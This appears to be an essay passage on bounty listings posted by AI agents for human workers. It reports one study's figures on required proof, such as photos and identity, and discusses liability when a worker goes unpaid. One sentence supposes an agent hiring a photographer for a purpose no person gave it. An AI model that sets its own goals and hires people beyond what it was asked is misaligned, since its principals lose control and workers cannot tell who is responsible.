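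*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined a later snapshot, from 31 May. After advertisements and other irrelevant entries were removed, 779 task listings remained, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Labels identified the requester as an agent or bot in 72 of these, or about 9%, and those 72 came from only 20 displayed names. The difference from the earlier 32.7% doesn't show a decline, because the first study classified listings by how they arrived and the second by their labels.

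The second study mainly measured what workers would have to do or reveal so that the requester could check the work.

| Requirement | Share of the 779 listings |
|---|---|
| Action in the physical world | 48.5% |
| Photo proof | 37.1% |
| Proof of identity | 30.9% |
| Video proof | 26.6% |
| Use of a personal online account | 24.4% |
| Repeated checks over time | 19.4% |

Physical action was more common in listings labelled agent or bot (75.0%) than in those labelled human (44.7%). That could reflect a few busy requesters, since research fieldwork made up 42% of the agent or bot listings and 8% of the human ones. The figures describe requested tasks, and more than half of the 779 listings had already been cancelled, so they don't show what workers did.

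Neither set of figures shows who set the intention. A listing that offers $25 for a photograph of a shop's opening hours could look identical to the worker in three different cases. The owner of a delivery business may have written it herself and used a script to post it, in which case the intention is entirely hers. She may instead have told an AI agent to update her list of opening hours, and the agent may have decided to hire someone. The agent then sets the worker's task, but it is still executing her goal, like the builder who directs a plumber. An agent might also hire a photographer for a purpose that no person gave it, and it would then be setting the intention in the full sense.

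The distinction matters if the worker doesn't get paid. The Restatement treats the program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so the worker's claim is against the business owner or the platform, however independently the software acted. But the worker first has to find out who the owner is. Nearly a third of the listings asked workers to prove their identity, yet YeckehZaare notes that the requester labels can't establish who designed or supervised a task. In the image experiments by Fügener and colleagues, an AI that delegated work did better than people who delegated, but an unpaid worker still needs a person or company to complain to.

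The worker is also the easiest person to blame. If the shop is later burgled, the police will have footage of her taking photographs outside. She can say she was following instructions, but she may not be able to say who gave them.
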